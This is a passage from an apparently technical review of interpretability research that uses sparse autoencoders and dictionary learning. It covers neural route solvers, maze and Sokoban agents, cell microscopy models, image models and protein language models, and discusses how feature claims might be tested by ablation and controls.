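A feature has a separate strength for each city. To see what it tracked, Narad and colleagues drew ten maps on top of each other, gave each map its own marker shape, and coloured all 1,000 cities by the feature's strength. They then looked for patterns in where the bright points fell, and describe three types that kept appearing:

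- Boundary features are strongest for cities on the convex hull, the outline that a rubber band would make if it were stretched around all the cities.
- Cluster features respond to cities in dense parts of the map.
- Separator features divide the map along a straight or curved line.

All three could be useful to a solver. The shortest tour always visits the hull cities in their order around the outline. It also often makes sense to finish a dense group of cities, or one side of the map, before moving on.

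The evidence that the solver has such features is only visual. Narad and colleagues don't report how many features belong to each type, or how accurately any feature picks out hull cities on new maps. They say that the types recurred across training runs, but leave measuring that consistency to future work. They also chose the SAE's settings partly by how interpretable the features looked, which partly explains why the features are readable. And they already knew the concepts of boundary, cluster and separation from decades of research on the problem, so a feature for an unfamiliar but useful idea would have been harder to recognise in the pictures.

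The good reconstruction is also weak evidence about individual features. *Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AM's activations each consist of 128 numbers. If Narad and colleagues kept that size, their dictionary has 512 features, with about 51 active for each city. For a dictionary of this shape, the guarantee of a unique sparse code described earlier covers at most seven active features. An SAE that combines 51 directions could reconstruct 128 numbers well even if many of those directions were wrong.

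### Boundary or position?

When 100 cities are scattered at random in a square, about 12 of them lie on the hull on average, and most of those are close to the square's edges. In the overlaid maps, a feature that detects the hull would therefore look much like one that responds to any city near an edge of the square, even though the hull feature would depend on the cities' positions relative to each other and the edge feature only on a city's own coordinates.

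The same question applies to separators in a simpler form. The AM's first step is a linear projection of the coordinates (*x*, *y*), so the strength of any direction in the resulting space has the form *ax* + *by* + *c*. If an SAE sets negative values to zero, the feature is active only on one side of a straight line. An SAE could therefore find straight separators from the coordinates alone, without any further computation by the network. Training another SAE on an untrained copy of the solver would show how many of the reported features arise this way.

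Some results from Askari and colleagues suggest that the AM relies on position more than it should. Rotating a map changes neither its hull nor the length of its best tour. Yet when they turned each map to six angles, the difference between the AM's best and worst gaps averaged 4.84 percentage points, compared with 1.03 for the network LEHD. This is not a pure test, because some of the angles tilt the square and put cities where none appeared in training. The AM visited the hull cities in the wrong order in only 0.03% of tours on uniformly random maps, but in about 40% on clustered ones. A solver that relied on a true hull detector might cope better, although clustered maps could disrupt it in many other ways.

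Probes also provide evidence that the encoder computes more than position. Zhang and colleagues trained them to distinguish links in the best tour from links to the nearest city that aren't in it. On maps of 20 cities, a probe on the initial projection of the coordinates did little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.52. The same kind of probe reached 0.83 on the AM's last encoder layer. The last layer must therefore make relations between cities easier to read, but these results don't show which dictionary features carry them.

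### A test for the boundary feature

Narad and colleagues describe their analysis as primarily correlational. They did not show that any feature changes a tour, and they list ablation and a control for coordinates as next steps. Testing the boundary feature could begin without ablation, by moving one city far enough out that another city, previously on the hull, now lies inside it. The second city's coordinates would be unchanged, so the feature should become much weaker there if it detects the hull, but stay about the same if it tracks position.

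The next step is to remove the feature. Let *h*ᵢ be the encoder's activation for city *i*, *z*ᵢ the feature's strength there, and *w* its direction. Ablation replaces *h*ᵢ with

*h*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ*w*

for every city. Since the encoder runs only once, the edit lasts for the whole tour. For the control, the researchers pick a random feature with direction *u* that is active at the same cities, and use

*h*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ(‖*w*‖/‖*u*‖)*u*

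which removes a vector of the same length. Repeating this with many control features would show how much damage an edit of that size usually does.

The two outcomes need different set-ups. For next-city probabilities, the decoder should follow the original tour, and at each step the researchers record how far the probability of the original next city falls. Otherwise one changed choice early on would make all the later steps impossible to compare. For tour length, the decoder should run freely. The effect on one map is then

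(*L*_feature − *L*_control) / *L*_best

where *L*_feature and *L*_control are the tour lengths after the two edits and Concorde supplies *L*_best. If the best tour has length 8.0 and the edited solvers produce tours of 8.4 and 8.1, the effect is 3.75%. The researchers would average it over many new maps.

A positive average would show that the solver uses the feature, but perhaps only to locate cities. To control for this, let *m*(*p*ᵢ) be the feature's average strength at city *i*'s position *p*ᵢ, estimated from many other maps. A third edit,

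*h*ᵢ − (*z*ᵢ − *m*(*p*ᵢ))*w*

leaves the part of the feature that position alone predicts and removes the rest. It needs its own control of equal size. If full ablation lengthens tours and this edit doesn't, "boundary" is probably the wrong name for what the solver uses.

Longer tours alone would also fit many explanations. A more specific prediction is that removing the feature makes the solver visit hull cities out of order more often than removing the control does. The starting rate is only 0.03%, so even a small increase would be visible in a large sample. If nothing changes, other features may carry the same information, so the researchers should also try adding the feature to inner cities.

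### Later causal work on routing networks

In 2026, Askari and colleagues ran causal experiments on the AM and two other solvers, but did not ablate any dictionary features. They first observed that the AM tends to sweep anticlockwise around the map as it builds a tour, while POMO, a solver with a similar design, sweeps clockwise. Both repeatedly move from the outer cities towards the middle and back. To measure this movement, the researchers assigned every city a depth by removing the hull, then the hull of the remaining cities, and so on. A boundary feature could help a solver follow this pattern, but nobody has tested whether it does.

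The researchers replaced the AM encoder's activation for the starting city with its activation for a city already visited. The probability of the original next city dropped more when the AM had chosen the starting city than when the researchers had set it. The decoder therefore uses something in that activation, but the experiment does not show which feature matters because it replaces the whole activation.

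Their evidence is stronger for LEHD, which has a small encoder and a large decoder. A linear probe on LEHD's decoder predicted the city two steps ahead about 80% of the time. They then worked out the route that would follow if LEHD took its second choice for the next city. Strengthening the signals for later cities on that route shifted LEHD towards the second choice, even though they had not edited either of the two competing cities. Random edits of the same size had little effect. The edited activations also stayed close to the originals, with a cosine similarity of 0.97, so the result is unlikely to come from pushing the network into an abnormal state. The boundary feature lacks this kind of evidence, although the evidence for LEHD came from probes with labels rather than a dictionary.

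Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Evolving Programmatic Bottlenecks*, tried to write down a procedure instead. They had a language model write and revise a set of short programs, each a rule for choosing the next city, and trained a small network to weight the rules at each step so that the mixture imitated POMO or LEHD. The mixtures stayed close to the originals in their choices and tour lengths. The rules are useful hypotheses about how the original solvers work, but removing one shows only that the mixture relies on it. The mixtures that imitated POMO also did better than POMO on larger maps, which suggests that they don't work in quite the same way as POMO.

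### Mazes and Sokoban

Dictionary learning has gone further in mazes, where researchers know what the map contains. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to read a list of connections between neighbouring squares and write out the path from start to target. The mazes had no loops, so each had only one correct path. The researchers trained SAEs on the activations after the first layer, then used labels and decision trees to find the features that indicated whether each connection was present.

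One transformer represented each connection with a single feature. Another, which handled word positions differently, needed two features for each connection, one of them shared by all connections. This may explain why earlier attempts to edit such networks along a single probe direction failed.

Spies and colleagues then switched connection features on or off in 200 examples each and checked whether the transformer's path was right for the altered maze. This test is demanding because random damage would rarely produce the correct path through a different maze. Adding connections worked better than removing them. In the transformer with paired features, additions worked in 35% of cases and removals never did, but the removal test used mazes with more connections than that transformer could handle. These experiments show that the transformers use the features as a map, but not how the later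 layers find a path through it.

The evidence for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, comes from probes rather than dictionaries. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network that keeps several channels of numbers for each square of the board. They trained probes to predict the network's future moves from these numbers, then edited the numbers to see whether its play changed to match.

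One probe predicted which way each box would move, up to 50 steps ahead. Editing the activations along its directions changed the box's move as intended in 49% of cases, or 82% when the researchers counted a success in any of the three alternative directions. Another probe predicted the player's own moves with an F1 score of 0.72, but edits along its directions worked in only 7% of cases. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a later study of the same kind of network, reconstructed much of the planning mechanism. According to Askari and colleagues, channels for particular directions hold pieces of the path, and the network extends the plan from both ends. The researchers had no reference algorithm for this planner either, but they could name the variables in advance because a Sokoban plan consists of moves on a visible board.

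## Cell microscopy and ecological images

Researchers could name the variables in mazes and Sokoban before looking for them, but this is harder with images of cells. A biologist can disable a gene, photograph the cells, and find that a network distinguishes them from normal cells, yet be unable to describe the difference. Cell Painting, a common method for such experiments, stains different parts of the cell with fluorescent dyes, and a microscope records them in several colour channels. *Conditional Neural Optimal Transport for Predicting Cellular Phenotypes from Molecular Structure* (2026) notes that these images are usually labelled with a drug or a gene rather than a visible feature.

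Donhauser and colleagues were unsure whether dictionary learning works only in domains that people already understand, so they tested it on cell microscopy images. They studied two masked autoencoders, networks that learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, with 1.9 billion and 330 million parameters. Both learned without text or labels from images of several cell types with altered genes or added drugs.

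### Five sets of labels in place of an answer key

The networks take six-channel crops of 256 × 256 pixels and produce one activation for each 8 × 8 pixel patch. Donhauser and colleagues combined these activations into a single vector per crop, with 1,664 numbers in the larger network. They trained dictionaries of 8,192 features on 40 million such vectors, so each sparse code describes a whole group of cells.

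They had no list of the features that such a network should contain, but they did know how each image had been produced. They first trained linear probes on the larger network's activations to find out which of these facts the activations encode:

| Task | Classes | Accuracy from guessing | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell type | 23 | 4.3% | 97.2% |
| Experimental batch | 272 | 0.4% | 87.8% |
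| Gene silenced with siRNA | 1,138 | 0.1% | 51.6% |
| Gene disabled with CRISPR | 5 | 20% | 94.6% |
| Functional group of the disabled gene | 39 | 2.6% | 32.1% |

CRISPR cuts the gene, while siRNA destroys the messenger RNA copied from it and often affects other genes too. The five CRISPR genes had strong, consistent effects, which made that task easier. For every task except batch, Donhauser and colleagues trained and tested the probes on different experiments, so a probe could not succeed just by recognising which experiment an image came from.

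Donhauser and colleagues did use labels earlier, to choose a layer. They used the one where a probe predicted gene groups best, which was layer 33 in the larger network. Someone with no labels would have to choose the layer another way.

### Iterative Codebook Feature Learning

Their algorithm, Iterative Codebook Feature Learning (ICFL), keeps the decoder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) but replaces the one-pass encoder with a version of matching pursuit, a sparse coding method from the early 1990s. For each activation, it does the following:

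1. It picks the five dictionary directions that have the largest products with the activation.
2. It finds the weights for those five that minimise the squared error.
3. It subtracts the weighted sum from the activation.
4. It repeats these steps on the remainder, for 20 rounds in all, and adds up the weights.

The final code has at most 100 nonzero entries. Training then adjusts the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error while holding the codes fixed.

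The earlier example with three directions shows why repetition helps. The activation was (1.5, 0.866) and the correct code was (2, 1, 0), but the encoder missed *d*₂ because it compared the activation with each direction only once. If matching pursuit picks one direction per round, it first picks *d*₁ with weight 1.5, which leaves (0, 0.866). *d*₂ now has the largest product with this remainder, 0.75, so the second round picks it. The third round adds 0.375 to *d*₁ and the fourth adds 0.1875 to *d*₂. The code is then (1.875, 0.9375, 0), and further rounds bring it closer to the correct one.

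Subtracting the strongest directions first also gives weaker ones a chance to be chosen, which should keep more of the dictionary in use. In addition, every 100 training steps, Donhauser and colleagues looked for pairs of entries with a cosine similarity above 0.9 and replaced one of each pair with a random direction. They then counted dead features, meaning those that were almost never active late in training, out of 8,192:

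| Method | Without whitening | With whitening |
|---|---|---|
| ICFL | 55 | 341 |
| TopK SAE | 7,640 | 8,026 |

With whitening (described below), the TopK SAE had only 166 live features, and each activation used up to 100 of them, so the code was hardly sparse. It could still carry a lot of information, which may be why probes did about equally well on TopK and ICFL reconstructions, although single ICFL features matched the labels better.

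The TopK SAE was probably a weak baseline, because 93% of its features died without whitening and 98% died with it, far more than in the largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained with precautions against dead features. Donhauser and colleagues also report that its training was unstable on whitened activations. The advantage of matching pursuit may not hold for other networks. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that on the language model Gemma-2-2B, SAEs based on matching pursuit reconstructed activations better than ordinary SAEs, but were worse for detecting concepts using a few features and took much longer to train.

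### Whitening on unperturbed cells

A dictionary that minimises squared error gives priority to whatever varies most. In cell images this is often ordinary variation, such as how crowded the cells are, rather than the effect of a gene. Donhauser and colleagues therefore measured how activations vary among unperturbed cells and rescaled all the data accordingly. They used principal component analysis to find the perpendicular directions *u*ⱼ along which the control activations vary, with mean μ and standard deviation σⱼ. Each activation *x* then becomes a list of the numbers

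*x̃*ⱼ = *u*ⱼ · (*x* − μ) / σⱼ

Suppose that among control cells, the standard deviation is 10 along the direction for crowding and 0.5 along the direction for mitochondrial shape. Disabling a certain gene shifts cells by 2 along the mitochondrial direction. Before whitening, ignoring that shift adds 4 to the squared error, while ignoring a typical difference in crowding adds 100. After whitening, the figures are 16 and 1, so the dictionary reduces its error more by representing the mitochondrial shift than by representing crowding.

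Whitening clearly increased the amount of information preserved in the reconstructions. With whitening, probes did almost as well on reconstructions as on the original activations for cell type, batch and the five CRISPR genes, but lost more accuracy on siRNA targets and gene groups. Without it, accuracy dropped for both methods. Allowing more active features helped much less than whitening.

Donhauser and colleagues call whitening a form of weak supervision because it depends on knowing which cells are normal. Biological experiments usually include such controls, but a route planner has no obvious equivalent. Whitening also magnifies any variation that is rare among the controls, whether or not it is biological, including a microscope fault that affects only treated cells.

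### How closely features match the labels

Donhauser and colleagues compared single features with the labels by calculating their average selectivity. This is the share of images with a given label in which the feature is active, minus the share of all other images in which it is active. They also used a stricter version, which instead subtracts the highest share for any one other label. Suppose a feature is active in 60% of images of one cell type, 50% of images of a similar type, and no images of the other 21 types. If all types are equally common, its average selectivity for the first type is about 0.58, but its stricter score is 0.10.

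The following counts are for ICFL with whitening, and include every feature whose average selectivity passed the threshold for at least one label:

| Kind of label | Features above 0.1 | Features above 0.2 | Features above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell type | 928 | 455 | 73 |
| Batch | 243 | 77 | 11 |
| siRNA target | 681 | 141 | 0 |
| CRISPR gene | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gene group | 166 | 37 | 0 |

The cell type results are good evidence that a dictionary can recover biological categories from a network never trained on text, so at least some features that match human concepts don't require language training. The evidence for genes is weaker, since no feature reached 0.5 for any gene.

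Some features may also have passed the lowest threshold by luck. With about 71 images per siRNA target, a feature active in a random 5% of images would more often than not score above 0.1 for at least one of the 1,138 targets. The average feature is active in only about 1% of images, a rate at which such flukes are rare, but some features are active much more often. Shuffling the labels and counting again would show how many of the 681 features passed by luck.

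Donhauser and colleagues also compared ICFL with CellProfiler, standard software that measures expert-chosen properties of cells, such as shape and texture. They turned 964 of its measurements into sparse features by keeping only unusually high or low values, with about 100 active at a time. On siRNA targets, ICFL's best features almost matched CellProfiler's, even though ICFL had over eight times as many features. Across targets, the two methods' best scores had a correlation of 0.71, which Donhauser and colleagues take as a sign that both detect similar patterns. But it could also mean that targeting some genes changes cells so much that almost any method will detect a difference, even if the two methods respond to different changes.

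### Checking features inside an image

A score for a whole image doesn't show what a feature responds to, so Donhauser and colleagues compared each small patch with the feature's direction and drew the results as a heat map. One feature was linked to the gene ALG-3, which helps to modify proteins in the endoplasmic reticulum, a network of membranes inside the cell. Consistent with that function, the feature's heat map for one image correlated more strongly with the stain for the endoplasmic reticulum (0.63) than with the stain for actin, which forms part of the cell's skeleton (0.16).

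Donhauser and colleagues' most convincing example relies on the fact that CRISPR doesn't work in every cell, so some cells in a treated well stay normal. They examined a feature linked to genes that help cells attach to their neighbours. An expert marked 121 cells in five images and judged that 31 had escaped the treatment. The heat map was dark for 27 of those 31, meaning a poor match with the feature. The escaped cells were in the same well and photograph as the altered ones, so a difference in lighting or preparation between experiments can't easily explain the result.

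The test was small, and its five images came from the eight that matched the feature best. The expert scored the heat maps after classifying the cells. The score of 27 out of 31 does not include how many of the 90 altered cells were dark, although a comparison of individual pixels found a difference between the two groups in all five images.

None of these tests shows whether the network uses the features. Donhauser and colleagues offer an indirect argument that it does. The larger network's encoder works with 1,664 dimensions but passes only 512 of them to the decoder, which fills in the missing parts of the image. Probes for genetic changes did as well on the remaining dimensions as on all 1,664, and worse on the 512 that the decoder receives. They did better on a random set of 512 dimensions than on those 512. Donhauser and colleagues conclude that the network may keep biological information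 for internal processing. Ablating a feature would test this more directly, because it would show whether the network fills in the missing parts differently without it.

### How an artefact can pass for a discovery

The probe for experimental batch picked the right one of 272 batches 87.8% of the time, and 243 features had an average selectivity above 0.1 for at least one batch. Much of what the network encodes is therefore about how and when the image was made. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) points out that researchers can almost never measure every source of such variation. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) describes a similar problem in a network trained on tissue images, whose activations clustered by the medical centre the images came from.

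Suppose a laboratory tests one gene on four plates, and light leaks into the microscope while the plates are being photographed. A dictionary learns a feature for the bright edge of the images. The feature is highly selective for the gene, and a biologist might describe it as a glow around the cells. New images from the same plates would confirm that description. Ablation might confirm that the network uses the feature, because information about the leak helps it fill in missing pixels. A clump of dead cells on those plates could mislead people in the same way, and would look even more like a biological effect.

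Looking at untreated cells on the same four plates would expose the error, because they would also activate the feature. Repeating the experiment on plates without the leak would also expose it. Donhauser and colleagues guarded against such errors in their probes by testing them on separate experiments, but they calculated selectivity from every image in a dataset, so an artefact in a single experiment could still raise that score.

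Deciding what counts as an artefact can also be difficult. For the genes PLK-1 and TMED-2, the patches that best matched the selected features were in areas without any cells. Donhauser and colleagues suggest that the features respond to low cell density. PLK-1 is needed for cell division, so disabling it could plausibly leave gaps, but putting fewer cells in the well could also leave gaps.

Treis, Moshkov and colleagues (2026), in *Same Encoder, Different Winner*, measured how much the surroundings of a cell matter. They fine-tuned several networks on ordinary crops and on crops with everything except the central cell blanked out. They checked how often the ten closest matches for a well included one from a different batch with the same treatment. On RxRx1, a public dataset that Donhauser and colleagues also used, the image network DINOv3 succeeded 74% of the time with the full crop and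 32% with the cell alone. Because removing the background more than halved the success rate, some background information must carry over between batches. It either reflects biology, such as how cells arrange themselves, or quirks that different batches share. This doesn't fit well with Treis and colleagues' conclusion that background information doesn't transfer between batches. The background mattered less in a dataset with randomised plate layouts from ten sources, so careful experimental design can reduce the problem before anyone trains a dictionary.

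### Withholding the labels

People already know many of the categories in ordinary photographs, so researchers can hide the labels and test whether a dictionary finds the categories anyway. Stevens, Beattie and colleagues (2025) did this with DINOv3, a model that learned from images without labels, in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on 100 million patch activations from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They then tested the SAEs on ADE20K, a different collection in which annotators had marked about 150 kinds of object and surface, such as people, roads and beds.

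For each category, the researchers tested every feature alone as a classifier, kept the one with the lowest loss on training images, and scored it on new images. Average precision measures how well the feature ranks patches of the category above all others, with 1 as a perfect score. Coverage is the share of categories whose best feature has an average precision of at least 0.3. Purity is the share of a feature's 16 most strongly activating patches that have the same label. The baselines were principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means, which assigns each patch to one of 16,384 clusters.

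| Method | Active entries per patch | Reconstruction error | Average precision | Purity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 1 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 3% |
| PCA | 256 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 8% |
| Standard SAE | 64 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 42% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 6.5 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 45% |

The Matryoshka SAE reconstructed the activations worst but matched the categories best, which is further evidence that reconstruction is a poor guide to whether features are meaningful. Later layers were also harder to reconstruct but matched the categories better, with average precision rising from 0.08 at layer 14 to 0.32 at layer 24, the final layer. This pattern differs from the advice for language models, where Gao and colleagues avoided the final layers.

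The SAEs clearly did better than the baselines at capturing a whole category in one feature. The difference is smaller for someone browsing the results, because k-means clusters were almost as pure as the best SAE's features. With so many clusters, k-means probably splits each category into small pieces, but a biologist can still get an idea from a small piece. Even the best SAE failed to reach the modest threshold for more than half the categories.

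Stevens and colleagues then turned to ecology, training SAEs on DINOv3's activations for about 56,300 images of fish. They tested the SAEs on 4,600 other images in which people had marked ten body parts, such as the eye, head and dorsal fin. Average precision was 0.61, purity was 0.93, and nine of the ten parts passed the threshold. They compare these scores with those from ADE20K, not with k-means or PCA on the same fish, so some of the improvement may come from the fish images being similar to one another and containing only a few large parts. Body parts that took up fewer patches were harder to recover.

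The researchers trained SAEs without labels, using many settings and several layers, but then reported the one that best matched the training labels. In a field without labels, nobody could make that choice, and typical results would probably be worse.

Matching a category also doesn't show that anything depends on the feature. Some of the same researchers had examined this in other image networks in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025). They changed a feature's strength, added back the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and passed the result to a classifier. Suppressing features for a bird's markings changed the predicted species as expected. Suppressing "sand" or "grass" changed how the classifier labelled those areas but didn't change its labels for the rest of the scene. These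 edits show that a classifier attached to the network relies on the features, but not how the network itself uses them.

### From known categories to unknown ones

Recovering known categories is a useful test because a method can fail it, as k-means and PCA mostly did. If an SAE couldn't find a fish's head, nobody should trust it to find an unfamiliar trait. But passing is only indirect evidence that a method can make discoveries.

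One reason is that the test starts with a category and searches thousands of features for the best match, whereas a scientist looking for something new starts with the features and has to decide which are worth studying. Finding ten features for ten body parts leaves more than 16,000 others unexplained. Some may track real traits that have no name, and others may track lighting, background or nothing coherent. The scores don't show how many there are of each.

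Known categories are probably also easier to find than unknown ones. People tend to name things that are common and easy to see, and the fish results suggest that SAEs find common parts more reliably too. Traits that biologists have overlooked may be rare or subtle, like the effects of most genes in the cell images.

A network trained without text may learn visible parts such as fins but not more abstract groupings. Stevens, Chao and colleagues compared CLIP, which was trained on images with captions, with DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. They found a CLIP feature that responded to varied images of Brazil, including its flag, Rio de Janeiro and the pavement at Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest DINOv2 feature responded most strongly to lamps. However, they searched the SAE's dictionary rather than the activations directly, so this particular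 SAE may have missed a concept that DINOv2 had learned.

A later version of the *Open-Ended* study comes closer to real discovery. It looks at *Heliconius* butterflies, in which different species have evolved very similar wing patterns. Stevens and colleagues knew which subspecies each photograph showed but did not give the SAE any labels for parts of the wing. For each of three lookalike pairs, they ranked the features by how well they separated the two subspecies:

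selectivity = 2 · |*A* − 0.5|

Here *A* is the chance that the feature is stronger in a random image of one subspecies than in a random image of the other. A score of 0 means no difference and 1 means perfect separation. This measure accounts for how strong the feature is, unlike the selectivity used for cells.

Of the 15 top features, five for each pair, 12 matched wing traits that experts already use to tell the subspecies apart. These matches can't be counted as independent, because the features came from several SAEs that may have learned the same thing. Two other features were too diffuse to interpret with confidence. The last responded to a white patch on the upper forewing of *Heliconius erato notabilis*, where Stevens and colleagues know of no well-documented trait that separates this subspecies from its lookalike. To test whether the patch reliably separates them, biologists would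 need to measure it on specimens from other collections, photographed under different conditions.

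## Protein and genome models

Researchers can often check a feature in a protein or genome model against a database before they collect new specimens or run an experiment, because biologists have spent decades recording what the parts of these molecules do. Researchers need these records because, as the interpretability company Goodfire points out, people can't see what a DNA sequence means by looking at it, the way they can with text or a photograph.

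### What the models predict

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, so a protein language model can process it as a string of letters. To train a model such as ESM-2, researchers hide some of the letters and adjust the network's weights so that it predicts them from the rest. The hidden letters are predictable because evolution preserves patterns that proteins need. In a common type of zinc finger, for instance, two cysteines and two histidines hold a zinc ion. If three of them are visible at the usual spacing, the fourth is easy to predict. A genome model such as Evo 2 is trained on DNA to predict each base, one of four letters, from the bases before it. Neither kind of training includes any information about what a sequence does.

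A model can therefore learn a pattern because evolution repeats it, whether or not biologists would call it a function. *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues, 2024) investigated how ESM-2 predicts protein structure and found that it had learned such patterns.

Curated databases provide labels for checking what some features represent. Swiss-Prot, the reviewed part of the protein database UniProt, marks which amino acids belong to regions such as binding sites and zinc fingers. If a feature is active on the amino acids with one of these labels and inactive elsewhere, the model encodes something close to the labelled property. A feature that matches no label is harder to judge. It could track a biological property that nobody has recorded, a statistical pattern with no biological function, or nothing coherent.

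A missing label in Swiss-Prot may only mean that nobody has looked, so some apparent false positives will be correct. Othello doesn't have this problem because the state of the board is fully known. The labels are also not fully independent of what the models learn, because curators assign many of them to proteins that resemble ones already studied.

### Matching features to Swiss-Prot

*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained SAEs on each of the six layers of a small, 8-million-parameter version of ESM-2. The activations have 320 dimensions, and the dictionaries have 10,240 features. Simon and Zou compared the features with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts in 50,000 proteins, choosing matches on half of the proteins and checking them on the other half.

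The ordinary F1 score would have been misleading here. One feature is active at just two positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, which are hundreds of amino acids long. It never marked an amino acid outside such a domain, so its precision was 1, but it covered so little of each domain that its recall was 0.011 and its F1 score about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore still count precision by amino acid, but they count recall by domain:

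recall = domains with at least one correctly marked amino acid / all domains

The feature marked two amino acids in each of the 45 domains in the test set, so its recall and F1 score both rise to 1. A high score therefore means that a feature reliably indicates that a domain is present, even if it doesn't show where the domain begins and ends.

Simon and Zou counted a match when the F1 score exceeded 0.5 in both halves of the data. In the best layers, 2,548 SAE features matched a concept, compared with 46 single neurons. The SAE features covered 143 different concepts, and the neurons covered 15.

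The first comparison exaggerates the difference, because each dictionary has 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons. The shares are about 25% of features and 14% of neurons. The number of concepts is better evidence for the SAEs, although a larger set of candidates has more chances to match each concept. Simon and Zou also don't describe keeping related proteins in the same half of the data, which would have made the check on new proteins more demanding.

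SAEs trained on a version of ESM-2 with shuffled weights had hundreds of features for single amino acids but none that matched the more complex concepts, so matches to those concepts must depend on something ESM-2 learned.

Across the layers, Swiss-Prot concepts accounted for less than 20% of the features. To describe more of the features, Simon and Zou gave the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet examples of proteins that activated a feature to different degrees, along with the proteins' database entries. They scored its descriptions as Cunningham and colleagues did, by correlating predicted with actual activations. The median correlation over 1,200 features was 0.72. The language model could also read the test proteins' database entries, so this result mainly shows that the features follow information already recorded, even where no single label captures it. The predictions were for whole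 proteins, so a description could score well without identifying the right amino acids.

A language model will usually describe a feature when asked, so an automatic description is not evidence that the feature represents a biological concept. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses a dictionary of 16,384 features for a much larger protein model, and GPT-5 agents have given each feature a biological description. The categories include 2,984 features for binding sites and 967 for compositional bias (an unusual mix of amino acids). These last features may need no biological explanation beyond the mix itself.

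*InterPLM* includes one direct test of whether features influence the model's predictions. Collagen has a glycine at every third position, and three SAE features track this pattern. Simon and Zou took a short sequence with one glycine and a hidden amino acid three places later. Strengthening any of the three features at the glycine made ESM-2 more likely to predict another glycine at the hidden position. Strengthening features that respond to glycine in general affected only the edited position. Later layers can therefore use the three pattern features as their descriptions suggest, but the test does not show this for features that represent binding sites or enzymes.

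### Missing annotation or false alarm?

One *InterPLM* feature, f/939, is active on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern that binds metal ions in a large group of enzymes. Simon and Zou found a protein, B2GFH1, that activated this feature strongly but had no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. Every other protein that activated it strongly did have the label. Either the label was missing or the feature was wrong about this protein, and several kinds of evidence could help to decide:

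| Evidence | If the label is missing | If it is a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Homology (similarity through shared ancestry) | The stretch matches known Nudix boxes along its whole length, and related proteins have the label | The stretch matches only close to the active position |
| Structure | The stretch folds like other Nudix boxes, with side chains placed to hold a metal ion | The stretch folds differently, or those side chains point elsewhere |
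| Experiment | The purified protein breaks down a typical Nudix target, and changing the key amino acid stops it | The protein acts on none of the typical targets |

Homology is the easiest to check. The Nudix box is 23 amino acids long, and seven of its positions each normally hold a particular amino acid. If all 20 kinds were equally common, a random stretch of that length would match at three given positions with probability 1 in 20³, or 1 in 8,000. A protein of 300 amino acids contains 278 such stretches, so about 3% of random proteins of that length would contain a match by chance. Only about one in five million would contain a match at all seven positions. A feature that depended on three positions would therefore produce many false matches in a large database, whereas a match at all seven is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

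However, homology is the least independent evidence, because ESM-2 learned from related sequences. An enzyme can also keep a recognisable Nudix box after losing its original function. An experimentally measured structure would be more informative than a predicted one, since structure predictors also draw on evolutionary patterns. The experiment tests function most directly, but a negative result could mean that nobody tried the right target. Researchers would also have to check that the altered protein still folds, because unfolding an enzyme stops it from working.

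Homology was enough to show that B2GFH1 has a Nudix motif that Swiss-Prot had not labelled. The stretch closely resembles labelled Nudix boxes, and InterPro, a database that combines several collections of protein families and motifs, already lists a Nudix motif in the protein. A feature for peptidase S1, a domain found in certain protein-cutting enzymes, also revealed a label that was missing from Swiss-Prot but present in another database. These cases show that features can help find gaps in a database, but neither is a new biological finding.

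Simon and Zou's third proposal concerns feature f/9046, which is active in bacterial enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. In one of these enzymes, Swiss-Prot marks the binding sites for the sugar-carrying molecule and for magnesium, right next to the amino acids that activate the feature. Simon and Zou suggest that unlabelled proteins bind both at the corresponding places, but say this needs further validation. This proposal goes further than the first two because it extends the labels of a single protein to others, so a structure with the sugar carrier bound would be particularly useful.

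### Features that predict heat stability

A database label describes part of a protein, but researchers often want to explain a measured property of a whole protein. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on a larger ESM-2 with 650 million parameters. They used the features to predict properties including the temperature at which a protein loses its shape. Their data covered 48,000 proteins from 13 species.

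Each protein has one melting temperature but a separate sparse code for every amino acid, so they averaged each feature's strength over the protein. A linear probe then predicts

*T* = *c*₀ + Σ *cᵢ* *z̄ᵢ*

where *z̄ᵢ* is the average strength of feature *i* and *cᵢ* its learned coefficient. A large positive coefficient means that proteins in which the feature is strong tend to withstand more heat.

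Probes on SAE features did about as well as probes on ESM-2's own activations at predicting a protein's heat stability, its location in the cell, and whether hamster cells could produce it. The SAE probes did better in most layers at predicting local structure, such as helices and strands. Overall, the dictionary mainly made the predictions easier to interpret. Adams and colleagues found that some features with large coefficients correspond to known causes of heat stability and cell location. They suggest that predictive features with no known function may point to unknown mechanisms.

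A feature's coefficient is weak evidence for a mechanism. Species that live in hot places tend to have more heat-stable proteins, so a feature for one species' typical choice of amino acids could predict melting temperature without affecting it. Adams and colleagues separated the training and test proteins by sequence similarity, which prevents the probe from relying on close relatives but doesn't remove differences between species. Researchers could test whether a feature still predicts stability within one species or, better, change the amino acids that activate it and measure the melting temperature again.

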